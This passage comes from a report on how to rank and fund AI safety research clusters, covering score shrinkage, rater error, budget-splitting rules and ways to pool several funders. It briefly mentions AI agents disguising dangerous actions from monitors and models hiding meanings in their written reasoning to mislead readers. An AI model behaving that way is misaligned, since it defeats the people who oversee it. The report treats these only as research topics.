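|---|---|---|---|---|
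| Monitoring LLM agents | 9 | 4 | 17.3 | 1 |
| Detecting abilities that earlier tests missed | 16 | 6 | 17.1 | 2 |
| Forecasting new abilities | 3 | 1 | 16.6 | 3 |
| Evaluation methodology | 14 | 14 | 16.1 | 7 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 3 | 2 | 15.9 | 9 |

The published scores of these five areas run from 17.40 to 21.25. After adjustment, only 1.4 points separate the highest from the lowest.

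Organisers also have to decide which average to shrink towards. The evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers share a category with two other ranked areas, and the three have a mean importance of 4.64. Shrinking towards that figure instead of 3.82 would leave the area's score of 4.67 almost unchanged. Either choice is reasonable, depending on whether one sees the area as a research topic like any other or as one of several tests for dangerous capabilities. A programme should choose before it sees which clusters would gain.

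Organisations that run many experiments face the same problem and have more data to solve it with. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that correcting the estimate for a selected option can call for a different method from minimising regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. Many analysts make no correction. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in a leading management journal and found that 53 used an evaluation method prone to the same bias.

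GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes no explicit correction for the curse either. According to titotal, it considers a correction hard to get right and believes that its close scrutiny of leading charities already reduces the problem. It does discount some weak evidence directly, for instance by multiplying the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because that benefit rests mostly on follow-ups to a single experiment. Applying a full shrinkage factor as well would penalise the same weakness twice. A shared programme could make this mistake if it applied shrinkage after its raters had already marked down clusters they knew little about.

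### Errors that raters share

The formula treats raters' errors as independent. Suppose all nine people who rated monitoring assumed that a monitor will recognise a dangerous action when it sees one. If AI agents can disguise such actions, all nine have overrated monitoring. Their errors don't cancel, and their close agreement makes the score look more reliable than it is.

If the errors of any two raters on the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

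σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding raters shrinks only the second part. With ρ at 0.3, a panel of nine is less precise than three independent raters, and a panel of a thousand is only as precise as 3.3 independent raters.

Shared error also makes k too large. A mistake that all raters make about one cluster moves that cluster's mean away from the others. Nothing in the ratings distinguishes this shift from a real difference, so the calculation above counts it as part of τ². If half of the apparent variance between areas in the survey were shared error, the right k for nine raters would be 0.38, not 0.76.

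An error that affects every cluster equally doesn't change their order, which supports titotal's claim that correlated errors weaken the optimizer's curse. Errors that raters share about some clusters but not others do distort the ranking.

Of the 43 survey respondents who described their background, 84 per cent gave machine learning or computer science as their main field, and 7 per cent gave public policy. Respondents were also rating their own fields. They could still disagree. The seven who rated feature and circuit analysis, which tries to trace how a model computes its answers, disagreed more about its importance than raters did for any other area with a published variance. But when such specialists agree, a funder can't tell whether they are relying on the same evidence or the same assumptions.

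A programme could partly check for shared error by asking a second group with different training to score the same clusters, then comparing the two groups' mean scores. A difference much larger than the noise in either mean would indicate that at least one group has a shared error, but not which one.

### If clusters differ by orders of magnitude

Defenders of ranking can reply that these problems matter little if some clusters are far better than others. Suppose the whole budget would avert 1,000 units of harm if spent on the best of ten clusters and 10 if spent on any other, with constant returns. Splitting the budget equally averts 109 units. Giving it all to the top-ranked cluster averts 505 on average, even if the ranking finds the best cluster only half the time. If the best cluster were worth 20 units instead of 1,000, the same ranking would avert 15 units against 11 for the equal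 split, and a programme might reasonably question whether the gain was worth the experts' time.

The best-known evidence for such large differences comes from global health. The philosopher Toby Ord examined estimates for about 100 health interventions in developing countries. The best prevented around 10,000 times as much illness per dollar as the worst and around 50 times as much as the median, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). The values were roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms followed a bell curve.

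Even so, k may be well below 1, because the errors in such estimates can also span orders of magnitude. In Ord's data, one standard deviation is a factor of about 5. An estimate of a cluster's value that multiplies three uncertain quantities can easily be wrong by a factor of 7. If three independent raters each have errors of that size and the programme averages their logarithms, k is about 0.66. An estimate that a cluster is worth 50 times the typical one then shrinks to about 13 times. If the typical error is a factor of 16, k is about 0.49 and the estimate shrinks to about 7 times. The correction is large, but a cluster worth seven times the typical one would still be a great find. The reply therefore still holds after shrinkage if the true differences are as large as Ord's figures suggest.

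The real differences may well be smaller than those in Ord's figures, because the figures are estimates and their spread includes some error. The reading list *Distribution of cost-effectiveness* has work on both sides, including an essay by Brian Tomasik, who argues that charities do not usually differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness. A funder can act only on expected values. One research programme may turn out to have been worth a thousand times another, but if nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed, their expected values were close. Research outcomes are uneven, and a small share of papers receives a large share of citations. But among the strongest grant applications, reviewers' scores hardly predicted which grants would be productive.

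Issue clusters in AI safety may differ less than health treatments do, for three reasons. A cluster's return is an average over many projects, so it is less extreme than the return of its best project. Organisers usually drop the weakest candidates before anyone scores them. Other funders may already have moved money into the most promising clusters, which lowers the marginal return there. But the harms at stake run from fraud to human extinction, and some clusters receive almost no work, so differences of a hundredfold are possible. No published data settle the question, and the survey's ratings cannot, because on a scale from 1 to 5 no cluster can score more than five times as high as another.

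The security panel's converted scale allows for large differences, but it also magnifies noise. The national deterrence strategy came first, and its nine ratings varied enough to imply a standard error of about 17 points. It was only 12 points ahead of tenth place.

In titotal's account, heavy tails in the true values weaken the optimizer's curse, because the best option is so far ahead that ordinary errors can't displace it, while heavy tails in the errors strengthen the curse. When errors have heavy tails, an extreme score may be a sign that the estimate is unreliable. The forum post *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on cases in which extreme performance indicates unreliability, so that the top performers are not the most impressive. Its author worries that comparing AI safety research with cash transfers to poor households may be such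 a case, because the value of the research is so much less certain.

### Tiers in place of a strict order

A funder who knows how noisy the scores are can publish the uncertainty with the ranking. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this, developed for grant proposals to Switzerland's main public research funder. The same steps would work for clusters.

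Heyard and colleagues use a statistical model that splits each score into the quality of the proposal, the strictness of the assessor and random noise. This shrinks the scores and corrects for assessors who mark everyone harshly. They then calculate each proposal's *expected rank*, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is at least as good. Suppose A has a 55 per cent chance of being better than B and a 90 per cent chance of being better than C, while B has an 85 per cent chance of being better than C. The expected ranks are 1.55 for A, 1.70 for B and 2.75 for C. A plain ranking of 1, 2 and 3 would hide that A and B are nearly level.

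Each expected rank comes with a range that has a 50 per cent chance of containing the true rank. The foundation draws a provisional line at the last proposal it can afford. It funds proposals whose range lies entirely above the line, rejects those whose range lies entirely below it, and can choose by lot among the rest.

Heyard and colleagues tried this on a fellowship call from February 2020. In three of the five panels, the line fell in a clear gap, so no middle group was needed. In medicine, the method funded five of 14 proposals, rejected five and left four to compete for two places. In science and engineering, it funded four of 18, rejected ten and left four to compete for two places. The middle groups are small partly because the researchers chose 50 per cent ranges to keep them small, which they call a political choice. Wider ranges would have put more proposals in the middle.

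The gain in accuracy over plain averages is modest. In 500 simulated rounds with 50 proposals and ten assessors, the average squared error in rank fell from 4.31 to 3.72 under the version that Heyard and colleagues recommend. Several of them worked for the foundation, and they invited independent checks. They accept that no statistical method can make up for poor data, so the method would not correct an error that all the assessors share.

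The reversal between the survey's top two items on importance meant little. On the assumptions used above, the 50 per cent range for true importance is about 4.18 to 4.68 for forecasting new abilities and about 4.29 to 4.64 for monitoring. There is about a 53 per cent chance that monitoring is really the more important of the two. A programme should put them in the same tier and choose between them on other grounds, such as cost or the quality of the proposals.

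The survey lacks the data to distinguish strict raters from weak clusters. In the Swiss panels, nearly every assessor scored every proposal under discussion, so a harsh marker stood out. The survey's respondents rated only their own categories, so if the interpretability specialists gave low marks, nobody can tell whether they were strict or their field was unpromising. Asking every rater to score the same five or six clusters as well as their own would reveal the difference with little extra work.

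## Turning a ranking into a budget

After adjusting the scores for noise, a funder still has to decide how much money each cluster gets, and the same ranking can lead to very different budgets. The funder can work down the list until the money runs out, or give each cluster a share in proportion to its score. If it knows how quickly returns fall in each cluster, it can divide the money so that the last pound does equal good everywhere. A funder that distrusts its scores can give every cluster the same amount.

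### Three clusters and £21 million

Suppose spending £x million on a cluster prevents w√x units of harm, where the weight w is larger for better clusters. A programme has £21 million to divide among clusters A, B and C, and its experts estimate the weights at 4, 2 and 1. The table's last column shows the result if the experts have the order backwards and the true weights are 1, 2 and 4.

| Rule | Money for A, B, C (£ million) | Harm averted if the estimates are right | Harm averted if the order is reversed |
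|---|---|---|---|
| From the top, no limit | 21, 0, 0 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| From the top, at most £10 million each | 10, 10, 1 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| In proportion to score | 12, 6, 3 | 20.5 | 15.3 |
| Equal marginal returns | 16, 4, 1 | 21.0 | 12.0 |
| Equal shares | 7, 7, 7 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

If the estimates are correct, the best split is 16, 4 and 1, because marginal returns on this curve are equal when shares are proportional to w². This split averts 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 21 units.

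Giving everything to the top cluster, A, does slightly worse than equal shares even when the experts are right, because the last £1 million in A averts less than half a unit, while the first £1 million in B would avert 2. Limiting each cluster to £10 million avoids most of this loss. Real programmes usually have such a limit, set by the size of the applications or their maximum grant, and here it matters as much as the scores do.

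Funding in proportion to score looks like a good compromise in this example only because the scores are true weights, which questionnaire scores are not. If a programme divided $30 million among the 15 areas on the 2025 survey's printed list in proportion to their promise scores, the first would get about $2.3 million and the last $1.8 million. The split would be nearly equal, and every area would get far less than the $10 million that the raters had in mind when they judged tractability. The same rule applied to the security panel's cost-effectiveness scores would give the public hub of security guidance 4.5 times as much as the shared taxonomy of terms, although a small team could write either.

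### When the order may be wrong

Let p be the probability that the estimated order is right, and suppose the only alternative is the full reversal. The 16, 4, 1 split then averts 21p + 12(1 − p) units on average. Equal shares avert 18.5 units in both cases, so the 16, 4, 1 split does better only if p is above about 0.72.

Smaller mistakes in the ranking reduce the benefit less. If the experts have confused only the bottom two clusters, the 16, 4, 1 split still averts 20 units. If they have confused the top two, it averts 17, already fewer than equal shares would.

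A funder can still use the experts' estimates without committing to one ranking. If the two sets of weights are equally likely, the average weights are 2.5, 2 and 2.5. The best split for those averages is roughly 8, 5 and 8, which averts 18.6 units whichever set is true, slightly more than equal shares. Averaging works because harm averted is proportional to w, so the expected result of any split depends only on the average weights.

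The advantage over equal shares grows as the evidence improves. At p = 0.72, where the 16, 4, 1 split and equal shares both avert 18.5 on average, the average weights lead to a split of about 12, 5 and 4, which averts 19.1. At p = 0.9, using the average weights averts 20.2, against 20.1 for the 16, 4, 1 split, so a funder who is that confident loses little by trusting the list. Using estimates is fine as long as the funder doesn't treat a point ranking as certain and moves the estimates closer together when they are doubtful, as shrinkage does for scores based on few raters.

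### A funding bar in place of a list

A programme can roughly equalise marginal returns without drawing a curve for every cluster. It sets a *funding bar*, the minimum good a grant must be expected to do per dollar, and funds every grant that meets it. The programme raises the bar if the money would run out early and lowers it if money would be left over.

Coefficient Giving sets a bar for its global health and wellbeing grants, which is the minimum good each dollar must do. It also funds GiveWell's recommendations and tries to keep its bar level with GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that the funder halved its bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x because it expected much more philanthropic money in future years. At the lower bar, a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns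 $50,000 a year, or must add healthy life at $100 per year. The funder also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, seven months after the original commitment.

GiveWell's share rose steeply because Coefficient Giving thinks returns fall more slowly with added spending at GiveWell than in its other work, so lowering the funding bar justifies far more spending there. A ranking doesn't show how quickly returns fall as spending increases.

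Putting both funders' estimates on one scale is difficult. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how the two funders compared their methods by assessing samples of each other's grants. Their estimates agreed closely for GiveWell's grants. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include more speculative policy work and research, its estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. The ratio had been only 1.27 in an earlier comparison with different grants and researchers. Coefficient Giving gave both funders' views equal weight and raised its conversion factor from 1.18 to 1.6. This change and a new figure for how much of the benefit comes through better health made GiveWell's recommendations look 44 per cent better, although the programmes had not changed.

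AI risk clusters are more like the speculative grants than like bed nets. On the w√x curve, tripling one cluster's weight multiplies its share by nine relative to the others, so a disagreement of that size would change the budget more than most of what a panel can contribute. A shared programme could still use a bar, but its reviewers would need to score a common set of grants to show how far their scales differ. Coefficient Giving also suspects that it mildly favours its own staff's work, and gives GiveWell slightly more than the calculated amount to compensate.

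All these rules assume that money is the scarce resource, but in AI safety it may be staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post, argues that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. If staff time is the constraint, a programme should compare harm averted per hour of staff time. A cluster with two large laboratories may then rank above one with 30 small university teams, even if a dollar does more good among the small teams.

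### Rules that need no probabilities

Averaging needs a probability for each set of weights, and under deep uncertainty experts don't agree on those probabilities. *Minimax regret* needs only a list of possible cases. For each allocation, the funder calculates the regret in every case and notes the largest. It then chooses the allocation whose largest regret is smallest.

In the example, a funder with perfect knowledge would avert 21 units in either case. The 16, 4, 1 split has a regret of 0 if the estimates are right and 9 if the order is reversed, so its maximum regret is 9. Equal shares have a maximum regret of 2.5. The 8, 5, 8 split has the lowest possible maximum, 2.4, so minimax regret gives the same split as averaging at even odds.

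The main objection is that the rule's answer depends on which cases are listed, not on how likely they are. Suppose someone adds a case in which B is the best cluster, with weights of 2, 4 and 1. In that case, the 8, 5, 8 split would avert only 17.5 units, for a regret of 3.5, while the regret of equal shares stays at 2.5. Between those two splits, the rule now selects equal shares, even if everyone considers the new case far-fetched. Similarly, a funder who is 90 per cent sure of the original order but follows the rule would still choose 8, 5, 8 from the two-case list, giving up 1.6 units on average.

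If the list includes all six possible orders of the weights, an equal split is best under minimax regret. It is also best for a funder who considers all six orders equally likely, because the three average weights are then the same. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a similar result for investors, proved in 2012, that the portfolio that best withstands errors approaches equal weights as doubt about the model grows without limit. An equal split is therefore right for a funder who knows nothing about the order, but a funder usually knows something about it.

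*Minimum shares* are a less drastic safeguard. The programme guarantees each cluster a minimum sum and otherwise divides the money according to its estimates. With a floor of £3 million, the split in the example becomes £14.4 million, £3.6 million and £3 million. This averts 20.7 units if the estimates are right and 14.5 if the order is reversed, compared with 21 and 12 without the floor. Since the possible loss is 0.3 units and the possible gain is 2.5, the floor is worthwhile if the chance of a reversal is more than about one in ten.

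Minimum shares become a problem when there are many clusters. A 5 per cent minimum for each of the 18 areas on the security panel's agenda would commit 90 per cent of the budget regardless of the scores. Splitting a cluster in two would double its guaranteed money. A minimum share can also be too small to fund anything useful where research has high starting costs. A programme that wants minimum shares should probably limit them to four or five broad clusters, each of which at least some informed experts rank first.

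### Dividing money between worldviews

Some disagreements are about more than weights. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained why Open Philanthropy did not put all its money behind its best guess. A *worldview* here is a set of highly debatable beliefs, about facts, morals and how to handle uncertainty, that favours a certain kind of giving. *Worldview diversification* means putting significant resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

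He illustrates how far worldviews can differ by comparing campaigns to free hens from cages with the charity that GiveWell then rated highest. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, and no good if chickens do not suffer in a way that matters morally. Most values between these extremes still make one option far better than the other, so one side of the budget is almost certainly a poor use of money, and nobody can run an experiment to find out which.

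Part of Karnofsky's case rests on diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the other nine, splitting the money equally does 14 units. Giving everything to the best does 10, since ten times the money only doubles the 5. The best worldview would have to be more than nine times as good as each of the others for concentrating the money to do more good than splitting it.

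The calculation shows that the funder should split the budget, but it does not support equal shares. If the same curve also holds for smaller sums, the best split gives the leading worldview a little over half the budget and produces about 15.7 units. Karnofsky noted that the policy does not mean dividing money evenly.

His other main argument does not require the worldviews to share a scale. If people with different values negotiated before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on what the others care about. On the same curve, the rich person would lose at most half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while everyone else would gain a great deal.

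Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes the funder's current policy of dividing money among four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The funder generally bases the division on how credible it finds each worldview as a whole, without comparing them on a single metric. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any one standard.

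The difference between this policy and averaging appears when one group claims much higher stakes. If one group of experts gives weights of 40, 20 and 10 and another gives 1, 2 and 4, averaging at even odds would put 71 per cent of the £21 million into A and 8 per cent into C, close to what the first group alone would choose. If the funder instead gives each group half the budget to divide as it chooses, A and C get about 40 per cent each. Averaging gives the correct result when both groups are counting the same thing, such as deaths averted, because the higher stakes are then a real reason to favour A. If they are counting different things, the tenfold difference between their total weights is meaningless and should not decide the budget.

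The main objection to worldview diversification is that it doesn't determine how much each worldview should get. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula, and its staff disagree over how to apply the idea. Of the two who explained its commitment to fund GiveWell, one saw GiveWell's safer grants as a modestly valuable form of diversification, and the other thought Coefficient Giving's comparison of funding bars already captured the benefit. A single funder can accept this because it answers mainly to itself and its donors. In a shared programme, each contributor would have a reason to call its own priorities a worldview and rate that worldview as credible.

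Many disagreements about AI risk also don't require giving each worldview its own share of the budget. Experts who dispute whether the dangerous period will come early or late disagree mostly about facts, and both sides want to avert the same disasters. A programme can therefore put probabilities on early and late arrival and average over them. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a looser approach to its AI work, in which one team plans for transformative AI to arrive within a few years while the other teams cover particular subjects and hedge across timelines. Separate shares make more sense when people disagree about whether present or future harms matter more.

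### What investors found about equal shares

People often cite investment research first as evidence for equal shares. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models for dividing money among assets. Most such models use past returns to estimate each asset's average return and how the assets move together, then calculate the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. On seven datasets, none consistently beat putting the same amount into every asset, because errors in the estimates more than cancelled the gain from optimising. The researchers calculated that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, take this as a serious challenge to the value of investment theory, since nobody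 has that much data.

A replication shows that an optimised portfolio can perform much worse in practice than with hindsight. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the tests with data up to 2023. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the return above a safe investment divided by its volatility. For US industry portfolios, the standard optimising model would have had a ratio of 0.55 with perfect hindsight. With only the data available at the time, it had a ratio of 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal weights. But on another dataset, with 24 assets, the same model had a ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal weights. No strategy was best on every dataset, though Gelmini and Uberti found more cases than the original study in which a strategy beat equal weights.

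Some lessons from portfolio selection carry over to research budgets. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* collects evidence that errors in estimated average returns do roughly ten times as much damage as comparable errors in estimated risks. Average returns are the closest thing in finance to a cluster's score. The paper also describes how limits on a portfolio's holdings can improve its results, even when the limits are wrong in theory, because they act like shrinkage. Minimum shares and maximum grants may help a research programme for the same reason.

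However, research on AI risk has no market to even out returns. Investors compete for good assets and bid up their prices, which keeps expected returns fairly close together, so equal weights give up little. If some research clusters really are 100 times as good as others, equal shares can be very wasteful. On the w√x curve, an equal split among n clusters always achieves at least 1/√n of the best possible result, which is 58 per cent with three clusters but only 26 per cent with 15.

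Investors also spread their money to reduce swings in their wealth. A research funder trying to avert as much harm as possible on average has less reason to fear a bad year, and Karnofsky points out that failing to do any good has no special penalty comparable to bankruptcy. The funder has to spread its money because returns diminish within each cluster, an effect that small investors can ignore.

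The other large difference is in the data, and it favours equal shares. Stock markets produce a new return for every asset each month, and optimisation is still difficult. A programme on AI risk might have one round of expert scores and no observed returns. The investment studies therefore support caution about optimising on noisy scores, but they cannot show that equal shares is the best cautious rule. Giving moderately more to the better-scored clusters may work better, as averaging did in the three-cluster example.

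### Paying to learn before spending

A programme can spend only part of its budget based on its first scores. The *value of information* is how much better the funder expects to do by learning something before it decides.

If the two sets of weights are equally likely to be right, the best split the programme can make now averts 18.6 units. If a study revealed the true weights first, the programme would avert 21. It would then need only £16.5 million to avert 18.6 units, so the study is worth up to £4.5 million, more than a fifth of the budget. A study that identifies the right order 80 per cent of the time is worth up to about £1.9 million. A study that would not change the split is worth nothing for this decision.

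A *reserve* is part of the budget kept back so that the programme can learn more before spending it. Suppose the programme gives each cluster £3.5 million now, holds the other £10.5 million until it knows the true order, and then gives the whole reserve to the best cluster. If timing made no difference, the total would be 20.6 units, 2 more than from spending everything at once. Keeping the reserve is still better if delay reduces what the later money achieves by less than about a quarter.

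That reduction could be large in AI safety. New organisations need time to hire and plan, and Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more to them than money received in two years. It also thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, in which case some late grants would be worthless. A large reserve makes sense only if the programme expects useful answers soon.

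Small exploratory grants can provide some of those answers. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, and asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest. A call like this quickly shows how many capable teams want to work in each area and what they would cost. A year of small grants can also show whether a technique works at all and whether teams reach their first milestones.

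These are mostly facts about tractability. A small grant may also help show how much of a risk a solution would prevent, for instance if a safeguard fails an early test, but it will rarely show how large the risk is. If experts disagree about the order of A and C because they disagree about the chance of an AI takeover, a year of exploratory grants probably won't change their estimates. The reserve would then delay the work for little benefit. Before holding money back, a programme should write down which result it is waiting for, when it expects it, and how each possible answer would change the budget.

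### Why bandit algorithms need faster feedback

*Bandit algorithms* choose between trying uncertain options and using the one that looks best. The name comes from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. One common version, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible payoffs for each machine. At each turn it draws a random value from each range, plays the machine with the highest draw, and updates that machine's range with the result. It gradually stops playing poor machines but still tries uncertain ones occasionally. Websites use such methods to choose between page designs, with thousands of visitors responding within minutes.

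A research programme makes few grants and waits years for results. Suppose projects succeed half the time in one cluster and 60 per cent of the time in another. A conventional trial would need nearly 400 grants in each cluster to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project made 60 grants in its whole first round. A bandit algorithm could shift money before the evidence was that strong, but with so few grants those shifts would mostly reflect chance.

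Funders also seldom observe how much a grant reduces risk, and more data would not solve this problem. The programme would have to give the bandit algorithm a substitute measure, such as publications or completed milestones, and the algorithm would steadily move money to clusters where papers are quick to write. Basic bandit methods also assume that the odds stay fixed while the algorithm learns, but the value of a cluster can change with each new generation of AI models.

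They could still help with smaller decisions that produce fast, reliable feedback. A programme could use one to find which form of outreach brings in the most applications reviewers consider fundable.

### How quickly a ranking dates

The 2025 survey became dated within months. Its organisers consulted experts on the list of sub-areas in October and November 2024, collected answers until 4 March 2025 and published in May. By then, O'Brien and colleagues wrote, new problems had already emerged from *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and from using more computing power on each answer to improve it. Their example was the R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released in January, when the survey was still open but its list of sub-areas was already fixed.

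New models can change the value of a cluster already on the list. For example, a model may write out reasoning in which ordinary words carry a hidden meaning, misleading people who read it. Open Philanthropy starred research on this in its 2025 call, and the work matters more once developers rely on reading a model's reasoning to check its behaviour. Open Philanthropy also said that its priorities would probably change.

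A ranking also becomes outdated as other funders spend money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, the laboratory that developed AI control, which ranked 15th in the survey. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which O'Brien and colleagues had named as an example of work in the top-ranked sub-area.

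If the good done in a cluster grows with the square root of total spending, quadrupling that spending halves the good done by the next pound. Raising spending by the same proportion in every cluster would not change their order, but these grants went to particular organisations, so the ratings from early 2025 probably overstate what another $10 million would now add in some areas relative to others. However, larger teams may be able to use money that the field could not have absorbed in 2025, which would raise the return. Estimating the net effect would require a new round of scoring.

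O'Brien and colleagues proposed a "live" version of the survey that would update continuously. This would keep the scores current, but it would also take up more of the time of specialists who are hard to recruit. And if funding changed with the scores every month, grantees couldn't hire a researcher for three years.

Re-scoring on fixed dates is more practical. A programme could set an expiry date for its ranking, perhaps a year after the questions close, and promise that existing grants will continue regardless of the new scores. It would use the revised ranking only to allocate the reserve and new money. Most clusters will be clearly above or below the funding line, so experts could re-score only the dozen or so near it and score any new candidates, including the 16 missing directions that the survey's respondents suggested.

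A new kind of model, a trial in which a leading safeguard fails, or a large commitment by another funder should bring the next review forward. The programme should name these triggers when it publishes the ranking. If it chooses them later, contributors whose favoured clusters rank low can always find a reason for an early review.

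## Several funders with different aims and interests

Funders of a shared programme, like the experts who advise it, can agree on the facts and still want different budgets, because they weigh deaths, financial losses, rights and the far future differently.

### How an average hides a choice of values

Suppose a finance ministry and a health foundation each pay half of a pool. Both accept the experts' estimates of how much harm the whole pool would prevent if it were spent on each of three clusters alone. The ministry treats a death as equal to a loss of £5 million, and the foundation treats it as equal to £50 million.

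| Cluster | Losses prevented (£ million) | Deaths prevented | Value to the ministry (£ million) | Value to the foundation (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks on power grids | 600 | 60 | 900 | 3,600 |
| Biological attack | 0 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |

The two funders rank the clusters in opposite orders. If each gives its favourite a 10 and scores the others in proportion, the ministry's scores are 10, 9 and 5, and the foundation's are 2, 7.2 and 10. The averages are 6, 8.1 and 7.5, so power grids have the highest average although neither funder ranks them first.

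Putting the whole pool into power grids may be a good bargain for both funders. If returns are constant and each funder instead spends its own half on its favourite, the result is worth £750 million to the ministry and £3,000 million to the foundation, which is less than each would get from power grids.

Averaging these scores ranks the risks as if each death were a loss of £12.5 million, a figure that neither funder proposed and nobody chose. Averaging the funders' money values instead would set the loss at £27.5 million and put biological attack first. The averaging method therefore determines how much a life counts, and contributors who see only the final scores cannot tell that it does.

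A programme can avoid this by asking experts only for the effects and asking the funders for the weights. In the example, power grids are the best choice if a death is valued at between about £6.7 million and £15 million. The funders can then debate whether they accept a figure in that range, which AI specialists cannot settle for them.

Some values can't be expressed as a weight. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents who wanted more money for monitoring AI agents also noted that it overlaps with surveillance, and wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control. A security ministry and a civil liberties foundation could agree on how many incidents a monitor would catch and still disagree about whether to fund it. A higher estimate of benefits won't persuade a contributor that regards a project as a violation of rights. The programme would do better to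 agree on conditions for such work before anyone scores it.

### Exaggerated scores

Contributors who know how the programme combines scores can also misreport their own. If the foundation cuts its score for power grids from 7.2 to 0, the average for that cluster falls to 4.5 and biological attack ranks first with 7.5. Biological attack is the foundation's first choice and the ministry's last.

The ministry can do the same. If each funder gives 10 to its favourite and 0 to everything else, fraud and biological attack tie at 5, and power grids score 0. Splitting the money between fraud and biological attack leaves both funders worse off than if they had both scored honestly, but a funder risks losing out if it alone scores honestly.

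No voting rule removes this problem completely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from three or more possible options, and does not just follow one voter, voters will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. A programme can still make exaggeration harder by keeping contributors off the scoring panel, asking for quantities that someone could later check, and publishing each contributor's weights, so that a funder who values a death at £50 million in one cluster has to explain a different figure in another.

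### Money outside the pool

Contributors usually also fund research separately, and a pool that ignores this spending will misjudge the marginal return. Suppose two clusters are equally valuable, and the good done in each grows with the square root of total spending. The contributors already spend £16 million on the first cluster and nothing on the second. Splitting a £4 million pool equally would add about 1.66 units of good, while putting it all into the second cluster would add 2. The second cluster should still get the full £4 million if the first is up to twice as valuable.

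Members may also change their own spending in response. Suppose the foundation had planned to spend £3 million on biological defence, and the pool then gives that cluster £4 million. If the foundation moves its £3 million elsewhere, biological defence gains only £1 million, and the other contributors have helped free money for the foundation's separate plans. This may be a sensible use of the foundation's money, but the pool's ranking was based on the assumption that members' own spending would stay the same.

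If the pool asks members for their spending plans, a member has a reason to hide planned spending on a favourite cluster so that the cluster looks neglected. Accounts from the year before the pool opened are harder to manipulate. The programme could ask members to maintain that spending for the length of the grants, or at least to report cuts so that it can revise the ranking.

Some funders already make a related correction for their own grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the fund deducts earlier emergency-style awards, called Speculation Grants, from the amount an organisation gets at the end of a round. An organisation due $200,000 that has already received $50,000 gets another $150,000. A shared programme would need to do the same with money from each of its members.

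### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises philanthropists, above all Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, on which grants to make. It uses the S-process (S for "simulation"), whose design it credits to Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The process was built for several funders who disagree, and it avoids a single average score, though it evaluates applications from organisations rather than issue clusters.

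1. Applicants normally need a Speculation Grant to enter a round. People chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund approve these grants.
2. Evaluators, whom the fund calls *recommenders*, draw a curve for each application. The curve gives the value of the next dollar as the size of the grant grows. They discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, which gives the value of letting that person direct the next dollar.
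4. Software turns the two sets of curves into grants, and the participants can simulate other ways of delegating the money.
5. The funder may adjust the amounts and has the final say.

Unlike a ranked list, the curves can be used to estimate how a larger budget would be divided. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund used them to simulate two larger budgets. With an extra $5 million, the largest increase would have been $780,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With an extra $15 million, it would have been $1.21 million for METR, which tests what AI models can do. The fund published these figures to help other donors decide where to give.

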